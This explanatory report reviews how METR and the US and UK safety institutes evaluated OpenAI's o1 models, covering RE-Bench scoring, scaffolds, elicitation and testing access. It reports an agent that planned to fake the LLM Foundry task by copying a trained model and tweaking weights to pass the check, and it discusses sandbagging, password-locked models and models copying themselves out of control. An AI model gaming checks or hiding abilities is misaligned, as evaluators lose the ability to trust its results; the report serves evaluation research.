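The restricted architecture task is a good example. The agent must build a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words around them, but it can't use division or exponentiation. A standard model uses both to decide how much weight to give each surrounding word. If the model's relevance score for word *i* is *xᵢ*, the weight is

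weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the standard weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent could instead set negative scores to zero and multiply the rest by a fixed number, say 0.3, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. But these weights double if the scores double, whereas the standard weights always add up to 1. The numbers inside the model can then grow from layer to layer until training breaks down. Layer normalisation is the usual remedy, but it also needs division, so the agent has to find an alternative to that too.

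### From raw results to a common scale

Prediction errors and running times are in different units, so METR converts both to a common scale on which the solution everyone starts with scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1. The task's designer writes the reference solution, typically over several days and with much more than eight hours of work.

Parikh confirmed that the scale in between is roughly linear. For a prediction error, where lower is better, this gives

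score = (starting error − achieved error) / (starting error − reference error)

If the starting model has an error of 6 and the reference solution has an error of 2, an agent that reduces the error to 3 scores (6 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. An agent that beats the reference solution scores more than 1.

Some gains on this scale are harder than others of the same size. Getting from 6 to 5 might only require fixing an obvious flaw, while getting from 3 to 2 might require a new idea, but each adds 0.25 to the score. An agent with a score of 0.5 has probably done much less than half of the difficult work.

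### The September result

OpenAI reported that o1-preview, in its adapted scaffold, made "non-trivial progress on 2 out of 7" tasks. It performed somewhat below the best public model.

OpenAI called this comparison imprecise because of problems with API speed (how fast the models' servers returned responses). Speed matters because the agents have a limited number of hours. An agent that waits three minutes for each reply gets at most 20 replies an hour, compared with 120 for one that waits 30 seconds. OpenAI did not say which models were slow. The model most likely to lose time was o1-preview, because it reasons at length before it answers, but the size of the effect is unknown.

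### The human experts

For the November paper, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people with professional machine learning experience, according to its DeepSeek-V3 report. METR drew these people from its staff's professional networks, applicants for its research jobs and graduate programmes, and matched them to tasks in their own areas. Unlike the people who attempted the general autonomy tasks, they could use AI assistants.

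METR asked the human participants to reach a good score within two hours and the best possible score by eight. These aims conflict somewhat, because someone pursuing quick gains may neglect a slower approach that would eventually score higher. The participants averaged 0.64 after eight hours.

Parikh thought these people were as close to expert as METR could get, but not the best in the world. For example, METR had little access to engineers at the leading AI companies. The agents would rank lower if the sample included more of the best people.

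### How AIDE works

METR ran the agents in two scaffolds, Modular and AIDE. Modular is METR's usual simple loop. AIDE is an open-source scaffold from the company Weco AI, and METR made only small changes to it.

In Modular, the model decides what to do next and works from a growing record of everything it has done. AIDE takes most of those decisions away from the model. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe it as a search through a tree in which every node is a complete program with its own score:

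1. The model drafts several different programs from scratch.
2. AIDE runs each program and records its score or its error message.
3. If a program has crashed, AIDE asks the model to repair it, up to a fixed number of times.
4. Otherwise, AIDE picks the best program so far and asks the model for a single change, such as a different training method.
5. AIDE adds the new version to the tree and repeats the process. At the end, it returns the program with the best score.

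At each step, the model sees a short summary of earlier attempts and their results instead of the full record.

Suppose the best draft on the restricted architecture task has an error of 4, and one change lowers it to 3.6. If the next change raises it to 3.9, AIDE goes back to the version with 3.6. In Modular, the model would have to detect the increase and undo the change itself, with the failed idea still in its record.

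### Short and long time budgets

Jiang and colleagues report that o1-preview in AIDE was ahead of human experts at time budgets of up to about six hours, after which people caught up. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* describes the same pattern for the best AI systems in general. They scored four times as high as human experts with two hours, but people scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours.

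Much of the agents' early lead came from the time people spent preparing. Parikh said that people barely improved their scores in the first two hours because they were reading the code and looking up methods. The agents wrote and ran a first solution within minutes. The people's preparation helped them later, while the agents tended to get stuck on their initial approach. At eight hours, the agents ranked between roughly the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human experts.

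o1-preview's best result was on the kernel task, where it wrote a faster program than any of the nine experts who tried. Jiang and colleagues describe this as beating what the experts achieved "within 64 hours", but no expert worked that long. METR estimated human scores beyond eight hours by taking the best result from several people, so the 64-hour figure represents the best of eight separate eight-hour attempts. It's still an impressive result, although a METR researcher later wrote a faster program by combining ideas from o1-preview's solution and the human ones.

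o1-preview did worse where the work involved a large codebase, or where a single improvement took several steps. On Rust CodeContests, it kept making small repairs to the same approach instead of looking for a new one. AIDE probably contributed to this, because always building on the best program so far can lead to a dead end.

### Many short attempts

An agent with eight hours can make one long run, or it can make 16 half-hour runs from scratch and keep only the best result. Researchers call the second approach "best-of-k", where k is the number of runs. Parikh said that 16 short runs did much better than one long one. o1-preview did best with two-hour runs, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs.

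Suppose a half-hour run has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, which scores 0.8, and otherwise scores 0.1. The average score is then 0.17. Over 16 independent runs, the chance of finding at least one good solution is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, so the best run scores about 0.67 on average, even though the model is no more capable.

Longer runs give the agent fewer chances to start again without the record of its earlier work. Barnes suggested that once a model has made a mistake, the confused record of the run makes further mistakes more likely.

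This is a fair way to compare agents with people only when someone can tell which attempt was best and a failed attempt does no lasting damage. RE-Bench mostly meets both conditions, since the agent can check its score during a run and METR can reset the virtual machine. The second condition would not hold if, for example, an agent could corrupt a company's only copy of its training data.

In the scaling law task, the agent may train models with up to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, and must then predict the best settings for a run of 5 × 10¹⁶. METR noticed that agents often scored well through lucky guesses, and left the task out of its 2025 research scores. In real research, picking the best of 16 guesses would require doing the large runs that the experiment was supposed to avoid.

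Sixteen half-hour runs use no more GPU time than one eight-hour run, but an agent with a 64-hour budget uses eight times as much as a person working for eight hours. At that budget, the best agents averaged about 0.6, still slightly below what people scored in eight hours. But the tokens for an eight-hour agent run cost $123 on average, about a fifteenth of what METR paid a human expert.

### Weak in one scaffold, strong in another

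Parikh reported that o1-preview did much better in AIDE than in Modular, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better in Modular.

Results on MLE-bench, OpenAI's set of 75 past machine learning competitions, are similar. With the AIDE scaffold, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of the competitions, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o and 7.6% for Claude 3.5. On an easier subset, Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE raised o1-preview's medal rate from 7.6% to 36.4%. They built AIDE, so they have a stake in this result, but METR saw a similar benefit on different tasks.

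Parikh tentatively suggested that o1-preview was more inclined to answer questions than to act as an agent. Barnes similarly thought that o1 tried to do most things in one step. AIDE suits such a model because each request is close to a self-contained programming question, and the scaffold keeps track of progress. A model that is comfortable running commands and exploring files gains less from AIDE, and it loses some freedom because AIDE works through a single Python file.

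This also fits METR's September impression that o1-preview was good at writing code in one step but poor at using tools. But a scaffold built around o1-preview's strengths wouldn't necessarily have worked. METR also tried having models propose and rate several next steps on RE-Bench, much as its adapted agents did on the general suite, but dropped the idea because it didn't help much.

The improvement between September and November can't all be credited to AIDE. OpenAI's September summary counted tasks with non-trivial progress, while the November results were average scores. Slow servers may also have lowered o1-preview's performance in September.

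### How o1 did

METR had not yet run o1 on RE-Bench when Parikh gave the interview on 12 December 2024. By February 2025, METR had compared o1 with DeepSeek-V3 on the six RE-Bench tasks other than the scaling law experiment. o1 scored about as well with one hour as DeepSeek-V3 did with 16 hours, where DeepSeek-V3's score was the best of 32 half-hour runs.

Given eight hours, DeepSeek-V3 matched a human expert at the 24th percentile given the same time. So o1 could probably do at least as much in an hour as a weaker expert did in a working day. Part of o1's advantage over DeepSeek-V3 may come from elicitation, since METR did little of it for DeepSeek-V3 on these tasks.

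### What seven tasks can support

Each of the seven tasks makes up a seventh of the average, so if an agent's score on the kernel task alone rises from 0.3 to 1.0, its average rises by 0.1. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and Parikh named the number of tasks as a limitation. METR also had no separate set of research tasks for developing scaffolds, so it did less elicitation than for the general suite.

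An agent can also get a high score by cheating. On the LLM Foundry task, an agent worked out, without being prompted to cheat, that it could skip training. It planned to copy a model that METR had already trained and slightly change a few of its weights so that the copy would pass the automatic check. METR discovered this by reading the record of the run.

The results support the conclusion that o1-preview could make quick progress on some self-contained research problems with a clear score. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on long, open-ended projects.

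These results also don't show what the models of late 2026 can do, since those models are far more capable. Even in December 2024, Parikh would not have been surprised if agents matched people at eight hours by the end of 2025. Newer tests are closer to researchers' daily work. *ARE-bench* (2026), for example, evaluates agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces.

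## Why the scores were read as a lower bound

METR thought o1-preview and o1 could do more than their scores showed, mainly because many of the agents' failures seemed to come from fixable obstacles, such as misused tools. It therefore treated each score as a lower bound on the model's abilities, and could not confidently give an upper bound.

### What a failed attempt proves

If an agent repairs a misconfigured server, the model can do that task, at least with that scaffold and perhaps some luck. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have written the right command in the wrong format. The failure shows only that one setup did not work, and evaluators can't try every setup.

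Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher, wrote in an online comment in December 2024 that elicitation gives "existence proofs" but rarely "completeness proofs". An evaluator can prove that a working prompt exists by finding one, but proving that none exists would require searching through every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many to try.

Successes can also be misleading, because a bug in the scoring code may let a wrong answer pass or the model may have memorised a solution during training. In its March 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR calls errors like the scoring bug "spurious successes". It allows evaluators to change and rerun such a task only if they find a clear bug, or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier. The rule is strict because a developer could make its model look safer by explaining away inconvenient results.

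The models could also do worse on real work than the lower bound from METR's suite suggests, because real work is messier than the tasks METR could score automatically.

### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

The guidelines are meant to produce a score that represents what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. METR gave three reasons for not just testing the model as it is. Someone might steal the model and modify it. If a company releases it widely, users will try many prompts and tools that the evaluators didn't think of. And a developer might have trained the model to fail the test while leaving the underlying ability intact.

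Because making every possible improvement during the evaluation would take too long, evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at why the agent still fails, and treat each failure according to its cause. They practise on a development set of tasks and then run the agent on the test set.

| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Example | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would remove it, and the same fix would work on almost any task | The agent submits an answer without checking it, although it has plenty of tokens left | Fix the problem, or count the attempt as a success |
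| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task might cause trouble on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or let it count if a reasonable attempt to fix it on the development set hasn't removed it |
| Real | It has no obvious fix, and more elicitation may not help | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Let the failure count, after trying to prevent such failures on the development set |

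An agent might write a plan for repairing a server and then wait for approval from a user who doesn't exist, until the attempt runs out of time. Someone with no knowledge of servers could spot this mistake, and the agent probably makes it on other tasks too. METR lists both as signs of a spurious failure. The evaluator could rerun the task with a line in the prompt explaining that nobody will reply, step in so the attempt can continue, or count the attempt as a success. If the agent instead misunderstands how the server encrypts its traffic, an extra line in the prompt won't help, and the failure counts.

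METR counts a failure as "real" even if better tools could prevent it, provided those tools would take a lot of work to identify or build. Correcting every spurious failure would therefore not make the score an upper bound.

Before they stop, evaluators must fix or work around every spurious failure on the development set. They must also address every major type of failure, or at least the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. An outside reviewer can then read the records of the test runs and check whether the failures counted in the score belonged there.

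METR called its recommendations only "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not confirmed by experiment that the three categories behave as it expected, and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. METR's *autonomy evals guide*, which contains the guidelines, warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure. For example, a new prompting technique might improve the model's reasoning on every task, even though no record of a failed run pointed to it.

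### METR's reasons for each model

In September 2024, OpenAI reported three reasons why METR could not set an upper bound on the capabilities of o1-preview and o1-mini. The models were strong at reasoning and planning, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many potentially fixable failures remained afterwards. Only a small proportion of the o1-preview agents' failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. METR believed that more computation while the agent runs, or a little fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), would bring out more capability.

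The reasons that OpenAI reported for o1 in December were similar but more specific:

- METR's first efforts to tailor the scaffold had raised performance significantly.
- After that work, METR still judged about 70% of the failures it observed to be likely spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.
- METR did not know which tool formats o1 had trained with.
- o1 showed impressive reasoning and completed an env_scientist task that METR had never seen a public model complete.

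The early gains suggest that more work on scaffolding could have raised the scores further, but they don't show by how much, because the first fixes are often the easiest. For example, if the first round of work adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, all the later rounds together add another 10.

The 70% estimate is more direct evidence because it concerns the failures that remained after the easy gains. METR apparently left these failures in the score. Its guidelines called for fixing them or counting the attempts as successes, so the published o1 result is probably lower than it would have been if METR had fully applied the guidelines.

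The env_scientist result shows that o1 could sometimes do reasoning that public models had not managed in METR's tests. A model that can infer hidden rules from experiments probably has enough reasoning ability for many of the simpler tasks it fails. But this was a single task, and the result may have been partly luck. If a public model had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail 20 attempts in a row about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The adapted scaffold may also have helped.

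### How many points the fixable failures were worth

The 70% figure makes o1's score look easy to improve. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that removing even some of the spurious failures would greatly improve performance, and that any caused by unfamiliar tool formats would be very easy to fix.

Chan replied that METR used a rather broad definition of "spurious", which covered many problems that it did not expect small scaffolding changes to solve. Chan estimated that in experiments with earlier models, about half of the issues METR classed as spurious could be fixed with a little effort.

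An invented example shows what these two estimates imply together. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts. It fails in the other 60%, and 70% of those failures, or 42 percentage points, are spurious. If half of the spurious failures are easy to fix, the attempts divide up as follows:

| Outcome | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Success | 40% |
| Spurious failure, fixable with little effort | 21% |
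| Spurious failure, harder to fix | 21% |
| Other failure | 18% |

Small fixes could then raise the score to at most 40 + 21 = 61%. An evaluator who counted every spurious failure as a success would report 82%, which is 21 points higher because "spurious" is defined broadly.

The score would reach 61% only if every repaired attempt succeeded, which is unlikely because an attempt that gets past one obstacle often meets another. An agent that stops misusing its file editor may still misunderstand the file. If repaired attempts succeeded 40% of the time, the same rate as attempts in general, the small fixes would add 21 × 0.4 = 8.4 points, for a total of about 48%.

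None of these numbers is a forecast for o1, because the 40% is made up, METR's 70% is approximate, and Chan's "half" is an informal estimate from other models. The true figure could be above 61%, since more ambitious scaffolds or further training might turn some of the harder failures into successes.

### The March 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Before it tested the o1 models, METR had tried to measure how much elicitation usually adds. In March 2024, it published a study of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The agents attempted 195 moderately easy tasks, including repairing servers, copying a simple web game and answering difficult science questions. They could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

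METR first measured the effect of OpenAI's post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. It tested the raw version of GPT-4 and two later releases with the same simple scaffold. The raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%. This gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold.

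METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the agent around it:

1. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools.
2. It added tools for browsing the web, editing files, viewing images and structuring the model's reasoning.
3. It had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step. Another version of the same model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose among them.

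The third change resembles the six-option scaffold METR later used for o1. Together, the three changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The measured gain is weak evidence that the work helped, but it doesn't show that the work was useless. METR gave each figure a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points. A scaffold can also make a model perform worse. Versions of two open-source agents, AutoGPT and ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

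METR tentatively concluded that an agent's abilities are hard to raise dramatically once its developer has competently trained the model to act as an agent. This may not rule out large untapped abilities in the o1 models. Because o1-preview had not been trained with tools, it was in that respect more like the raw GPT-4 than the June 2023 release, so the 25-point gain from post-training may be the more relevant comparison. o1's trouble with its tools suggests that a similar argument applies to it, though less clearly, since it had been trained with some tool formats. On this reading, OpenAI could have improved the agents more through further training than METR could through further scaffolding.

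Neither gain is precise enough to apply directly to o1. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, so better prompting might have narrowed the 25-point gap. It had also picked tasks whose difficulty suited these agents, which tends to exaggerate the differences between them. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and full access might have produced larger gains.

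### Safety margins

These measurements were meant to help set a safety margin, an allowance for abilities that an evaluation has not yet brought out. In its example protocol, METR (2024) recommends adding this margin to a model's score before comparing it with a danger threshold. The right size depends on the developer's plans. The margin must cover the effect of extra scale if the developer plans to train a larger version, and any further training outsiders might do if the developer plans to publish the model for anyone to download.

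Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model scores 45%. Adding a margin of 8 points, the gain from METR's own work on GPT-4, brings the score to 53%, which is below the threshold, so the model passes. Adding 25 points, the gain from OpenAI's post-training, brings it to 70%, and the model fails. This example only illustrates how much the choice of margin can matter, because real margins would have to come from the same tasks as the threshold.

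METR did not think it could yet defend a general rule for turning scores into precautions, but it did offer one very conservative rule. The protocol converts a model's success rates into a length of time. If that time is below one hour, METR considered it unlikely that using the model, or scaling it up by as much as four times, would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The two-hour result for o1 comes from a different calculation, so it doesn't show whether o1 would fall below one hour under the protocol's method.

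Evaluators need to elicit a model's abilities thoroughly even when they use safety margins. METR judges elicitation sufficient if another team couldn't "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance. If a team at an AI company can't find much greater abilities in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that others would need a large effort to find them. The team might still have missed a simple trick, and general progress on agents might make improvements easier later.

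The o1 evaluations fell short of this standard. Chan said that a few days of human effort had substantially improved o1-preview's performance as an agent, and METR knew of many failures in both models that more work might fix.

### Deciding on a release without an upper bound

Mowshowitz objected that a company needs an upper bound to decide whether a model is safe, and that OpenAI had only a lower bound. A lower bound below a danger threshold is not by itself a reason to release a model, though one above the threshold is a reason not to.

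Mowshowitz suspected that spurious failures like those METR had found also affected OpenAI's own ratings for autonomy and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz thought o1 could plausibly deserve a Medium rating in more categories but was unlikely to deserve a High one. The greater worry was that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a future model Medium when its abilities were High, and then release it.

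OpenAI's own hacking tests give this suspicion some support. A near-final version of o1 solved 13% of the college-level challenges, while o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. METR's guidelines list poor training in following instructions as a cause of spurious failures, so the lower score is only weak evidence that o1 was worse at hacking.

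Mowshowitz wrongly assumed that METR had tested the released o1. Chan pointed out that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint, but broadly agreed that evaluations might systematically underestimate new models. If anything, the correction strengthens this concern, because OpenAI later wrote that o1 became better at following formats and instructions after its near-final checkpoint, and agents need those skills to use tools. Still, one checkpoint's success at a task does not prove that a later checkpoint can do it.

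OpenAI called its own tests a lower bound, noting that longer runs and new kinds of interaction might reveal behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers had seen. Studies of how a model affects people might also miss effects that appear only after weeks or months of use. OpenAI concluded that it should release models in stages and monitor how people use them. This is a reasonable precaution for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can restrict or withdraw it. But it means OpenAI may discover a dangerous ability only after users have access to it.

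Chan suggested giving evaluators an advantage over ordinary users before release, such as a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests, or permission to fine-tune it. If evaluators still can't get the model to do something dangerous, users with fewer options are less likely to succeed. OpenAI had given experts a model that did not refuse in its early biological tests, but Chan said that evaluators rarely get such a substantial advantage.

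*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) provides some experimental evidence that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss. The researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough, even when they came from a narrow subject area. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could only judge the quality of the answers, but it was less reliable. The researchers hid these abilities deliberately, so the results may not carry over to failures that arise naturally, such as o1's trouble with tools.

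Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a failed attempt at elicitation can support an upper bound only if the testers are more capable than the people they stand in for. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably both more numerous and individually more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

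No team can match the whole machine learning research community, which may invent better scaffolds and training methods after the test. Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve, so that the developer can respond to new dangers. An upper bound of this kind is temporary, and it stops being useful if someone steals the model and improves it elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends putting about as much effort into elicitation as a motivated attacker would. It says there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is right.

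The amount of computation an agent may use is one part of that effort, and it seems to have become more important since 2024. The GPT-4 agents in METR's March 2024 study did not improve beyond 500,000 tokens, and METR wrote that agents generally didn't make good use of much more computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of up to 12 newer models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The researchers gave the models larger token budgets, condensed the record of long runs so the models could keep working, and allowed repeated submissions.

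Larger token budgets substantially improved scores on several of the benchmarks, including the cybersecurity tests. The researchers also found that testing with one fixed budget can understate the abilities of more advanced models by a larger amount, so a limit that made little difference to GPT-4 could hide much of what a newer model can do. They recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing successive models at the same budgets.

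## What limited testing time and access left out

METR stopped testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, six days after receiving it and three days before its release. It tested a version of o1 that OpenAI later changed, and knew little about how OpenAI had trained the model. These conditions probably lowered the scores, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Six to fourteen days

OpenAI gave METR access in stages, starting with an early version of o1-preview.

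| Model | Access from | Days until testing ended |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview-early | 26 August | 14 |
| o1-mini | 28 August | 12 |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 6 |

The six days ran from a Tuesday to a Monday and included a weekend. OpenAI's outside testers as a group had used various versions of the models since early August, so a testable version existed about three weeks before METR began.

After running the tasks, evaluators also have to find out why the agent failed. If METR ran 77 tasks five times each, one person spending ten minutes on each of the 385 records would need about 64 hours, or eight working days, to read them all once.

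A team can share the reading, but it has to test changes to the scaffold in order, because METR can't tell whether a change helped until it has run the agent again. If each round of reading, fixing and rerunning took two days, METR would have had time for seven rounds with the early version and three with the later one.

On 3 September, METR could probably reuse the scaffold it had developed during the previous eight days, which would save time if both versions failed in the same ways. But testing ended while small changes were still raising scores.

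OpenAI did not give METR's access dates for o1. It said only that outside testers had various versions between October and early December 2024.

### What METR did not know about o1

OpenAI acknowledged that METR lacked the tool-use formats o1 was trained with. For example, a developer might train a model to request a command by writing a structured record with the tool's name in one field and the command in another. If the evaluator's scaffold expects the command between two tags instead, the model has to depart from its training at every step.

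Even rare errors add up over a long task. An agent that writes 2% of its commands in the wrong format would have a 55% chance of making at least one such error over 40 commands (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). If the scaffold returns a clear error message, the agent may lose only a step. Without one, the whole attempt may fail.

The tools can also be unfamiliar to the model. A model that has learned to edit files by replacing a single line may do badly with a tool that requires rewriting the whole file. METR could try several designs and keep the best one, but each trial would use some of its limited time. With GPT-4, METR had been able to switch to OpenAI's own format as the first step in improving its agent.

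METR also lacked other information about o1's training that would have helped it understand the model's strengths and weaknesses, so it had to infer such things from the model's failures. For example, OpenAI might have trained o1 mainly on problems that the model could finish in one answer. If so, a scaffold that asks for one small command at a time would suit o1 badly, and a better prompt might correct its tendency to submit work too early. An evaluator who knew this could ask for larger pieces of work from the start.

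Access to a model's reasoning would help to explain its failures. If an agent gives up on a server repair, for example, its reasoning may show that it thought it had no permission to restart the server. Without the reasoning, the same attempt could look like ignorance of how servers work. Apollo Research could not read o1's hidden chain of thought and instead prompted the model for brief summaries of it. OpenAI did not specify whether METR had the same restriction.

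Refusals can lower scores as well. In OpenAI's replication tests, o1-preview often refused to build a copy of OpenAI's API, which reduced its success on some of the smaller steps. At least one METR task carries a similar risk because it requires the agent to build a fake version of Anthropic's API that steals users' access keys. A model that refuses this task scores zero even if it could do the work. An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing a version without refusal training, but OpenAI did not report giving METR one.

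### The checkpoint problem

METR tested an earlier checkpoint, so its two-hour result does not measure the o1 that OpenAI released in December or o1 pro, which uses more computation for each answer.

OpenAI's own tests show how much a model can change shortly before release. The company ran most of them on a near-final version of o1-preview, then repeated some on the final one.

| Test | Near-final o1-preview | Final o1-preview |
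|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 28.4% | 41.4% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 0% | 0% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| ProtocolQA (faults in biology lab procedures) | 73.1% | 81% |

The change on SWE-bench Verified is too large to be chance. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 issues for the near-final version, and with that many issues the random error in each score is only about two percentage points. The change also reversed the comparison with GPT-4o, which scored 33.2%. The final version of o1-preview was clearly better than GPT-4o at fixing software, but an evaluator with only the near-final version would have concluded that o1-preview was worse.

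OpenAI did not explain the jump, but it also reported that a version of o1-preview without the final safety training scored 38.4%, ten points above the near-final version. On the hacking challenges, too, the final model roughly matched the version without safety training. The near-final version therefore probably already had the underlying ability, but something in its last stages of training had made that ability harder to use.

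These figures can't be used to correct METR's o1 score, because SWE-bench Verified tests a narrower skill and OpenAI ran it with a scaffold that needs little tool use. The change could be larger for o1 if its checkpoint was further from release than the near-final o1-preview was. Later training can also lower some scores, for example by making a model refuse more often. Still, the 13-point shift is larger than the 10-point gap METR later measured between o1-preview and o1 on HCAST, which suggests that the choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the choice of model.

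### The US and UK evaluation of o1

The US and UK AI safety institutes faced similar obstacles when they tested o1. They had access for a limited period before release, and the early version they tested did not have all the safety measures OpenAI planned for the public one. They reported that this version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output.

Their agents used ReAct-style loops, much like METR's baseline scaffold. To cope with o1's problems, the institutes adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They worked in stages:

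1. They ran preliminary tests on a development set of tasks and reviewed the results by hand.
2. They changed prompts and environments to fix the problems they found.
3. They ran the full evaluation, and found that some problems remained.
4. They returned to the development set to make those problems less frequent.
5. They ran the full evaluation again, and reported their findings to OpenAI before the release.

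UK AISI's results are a useful comparison because it adapted just over half of its task families for software, machine learning and general reasoning from METR's. o1 succeeded on 50% of attempts at the software tasks, compared with 67% for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 scored 57% on the general reasoning tasks, about the same as o1-preview. Both o1 and Claude scored 2% on the machine learning tasks.

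The software result fits METR's finding that o1 trailed Claude until it had an adapted scaffold, and suggests that fixing serious errors was not enough to show what o1 could do. UK AISI had developed its software agent on practice tasks with Claude and GPT-4o, fixing serious errors but not otherwise adjusting the design to raise scores. But the two evaluations used different mixes of tasks, so the scaffold may not explain all of the difference.

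o1 did better in the American hacking tests. It solved 45% of 40 competition challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. A reader who saw only one of these results could come away with the wrong idea of how o1 compared with its rivals.

The institutes acknowledged that a version of o1 better optimised for tool use might score higher on many of the tests. They also spent much less on each task than a person's work would have cost, so more attempts or longer runs might have raised the scores. Their error bars covered random variation between tasks but not the effect of a different agent design.

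### Proposed remedies

US AISI and UK AISI thought longer evaluations with more resources and more agent designs would allow clearer conclusions. They also recommended monitoring models under realistic conditions after release.

Longer testing can make the checkpoint problem worse. Developers often change a model until shortly before they release it, so a long evaluation has to start on an early version unless the company delays the release. METR's schedule in September had this problem, with 14 days on an early o1-preview and six on a later one. Evaluators could develop the scaffold on the early version and rerun the tasks on the final one. Six days might be enough for the rerun if the final model does not fail in new ways.

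Sharing information would take less time. OpenAI could have described o1's tool formats in a short document without delaying the release. The main drawback is the risk of revealing trade secrets, which a confidentiality agreement can reduce.

OpenAI put more weight on gradual release and monitoring. It used automated classifiers to warn users or block unsafe requests, and it could suspend people who misused the models. In September, it had also said that it favored gradual deployment partly to involve everyone affected by the technology in discussions about its safety.

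Relying on monitoring after release was a reasonable risk for o1-preview, which had failed all the main replication tasks. The risk grows as models become more capable, because the first user to discover a dangerous ability may want to use it.

METR argued in January 2025 that testing at the point of release comes too late for some dangers. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, it compared such testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests work because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company:

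- Someone could steal the model. Withdrawing a public model ends misuse through the company's service, but a trained model remains a target for thieves even if nobody is using it.
- Employees could misuse it in secret.
- The model itself could pursue goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control. This could happen even during training.

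METR still considered testing before release likely to be necessary, because it can prevent harms such as outsiders using a model for cybercrime. It also wanted companies to forecast what their next models would be able to do, and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It called for better security, monitoring of internal use, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It wanted companies to publish how they planned to make decisions about risk, although it accepted that some details should stay secret for security reasons.

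This argument holds however good the tests were. Even if METR had measured o1-preview perfectly by 9 September, it could not have prevented a theft in August. Testing that late probably mattered little for a model as limited as o1-preview, but it matters more when a company uses a stronger model internally for months before releasing it, or never releases it.

OpenAI and METR wanted to add safeguards at different stages, one before release and the other after. A company could adopt both proposals.

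### Better access to single models

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, addressed two of the earlier gaps. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. Scores alone could not have supported that conclusion, since a model that hides an ability gets the same score as one that lacks it.

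METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about matters METR could not check from outside. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, but it had to rely on OpenAI to answer accurately.

Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the public version of the GPT-5 report omitted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

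By June 2026, OpenAI was providing much of what METR had lacked for o1. METR (2026) lists what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | o1, late 2024 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | An earlier checkpoint | The final checkpoint, plus a "railfree" version |
| Help with tools | No information on the formats used in training | A guide for outside evaluators on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
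| Reasoning | Access not specified | The raw chain of thought |
| Background information | Little about training | Answers to a questionnaire on key claims about risk |

A "railfree" model is presumably one without the usual safety restrictions, which would deal with the problem of refusals.

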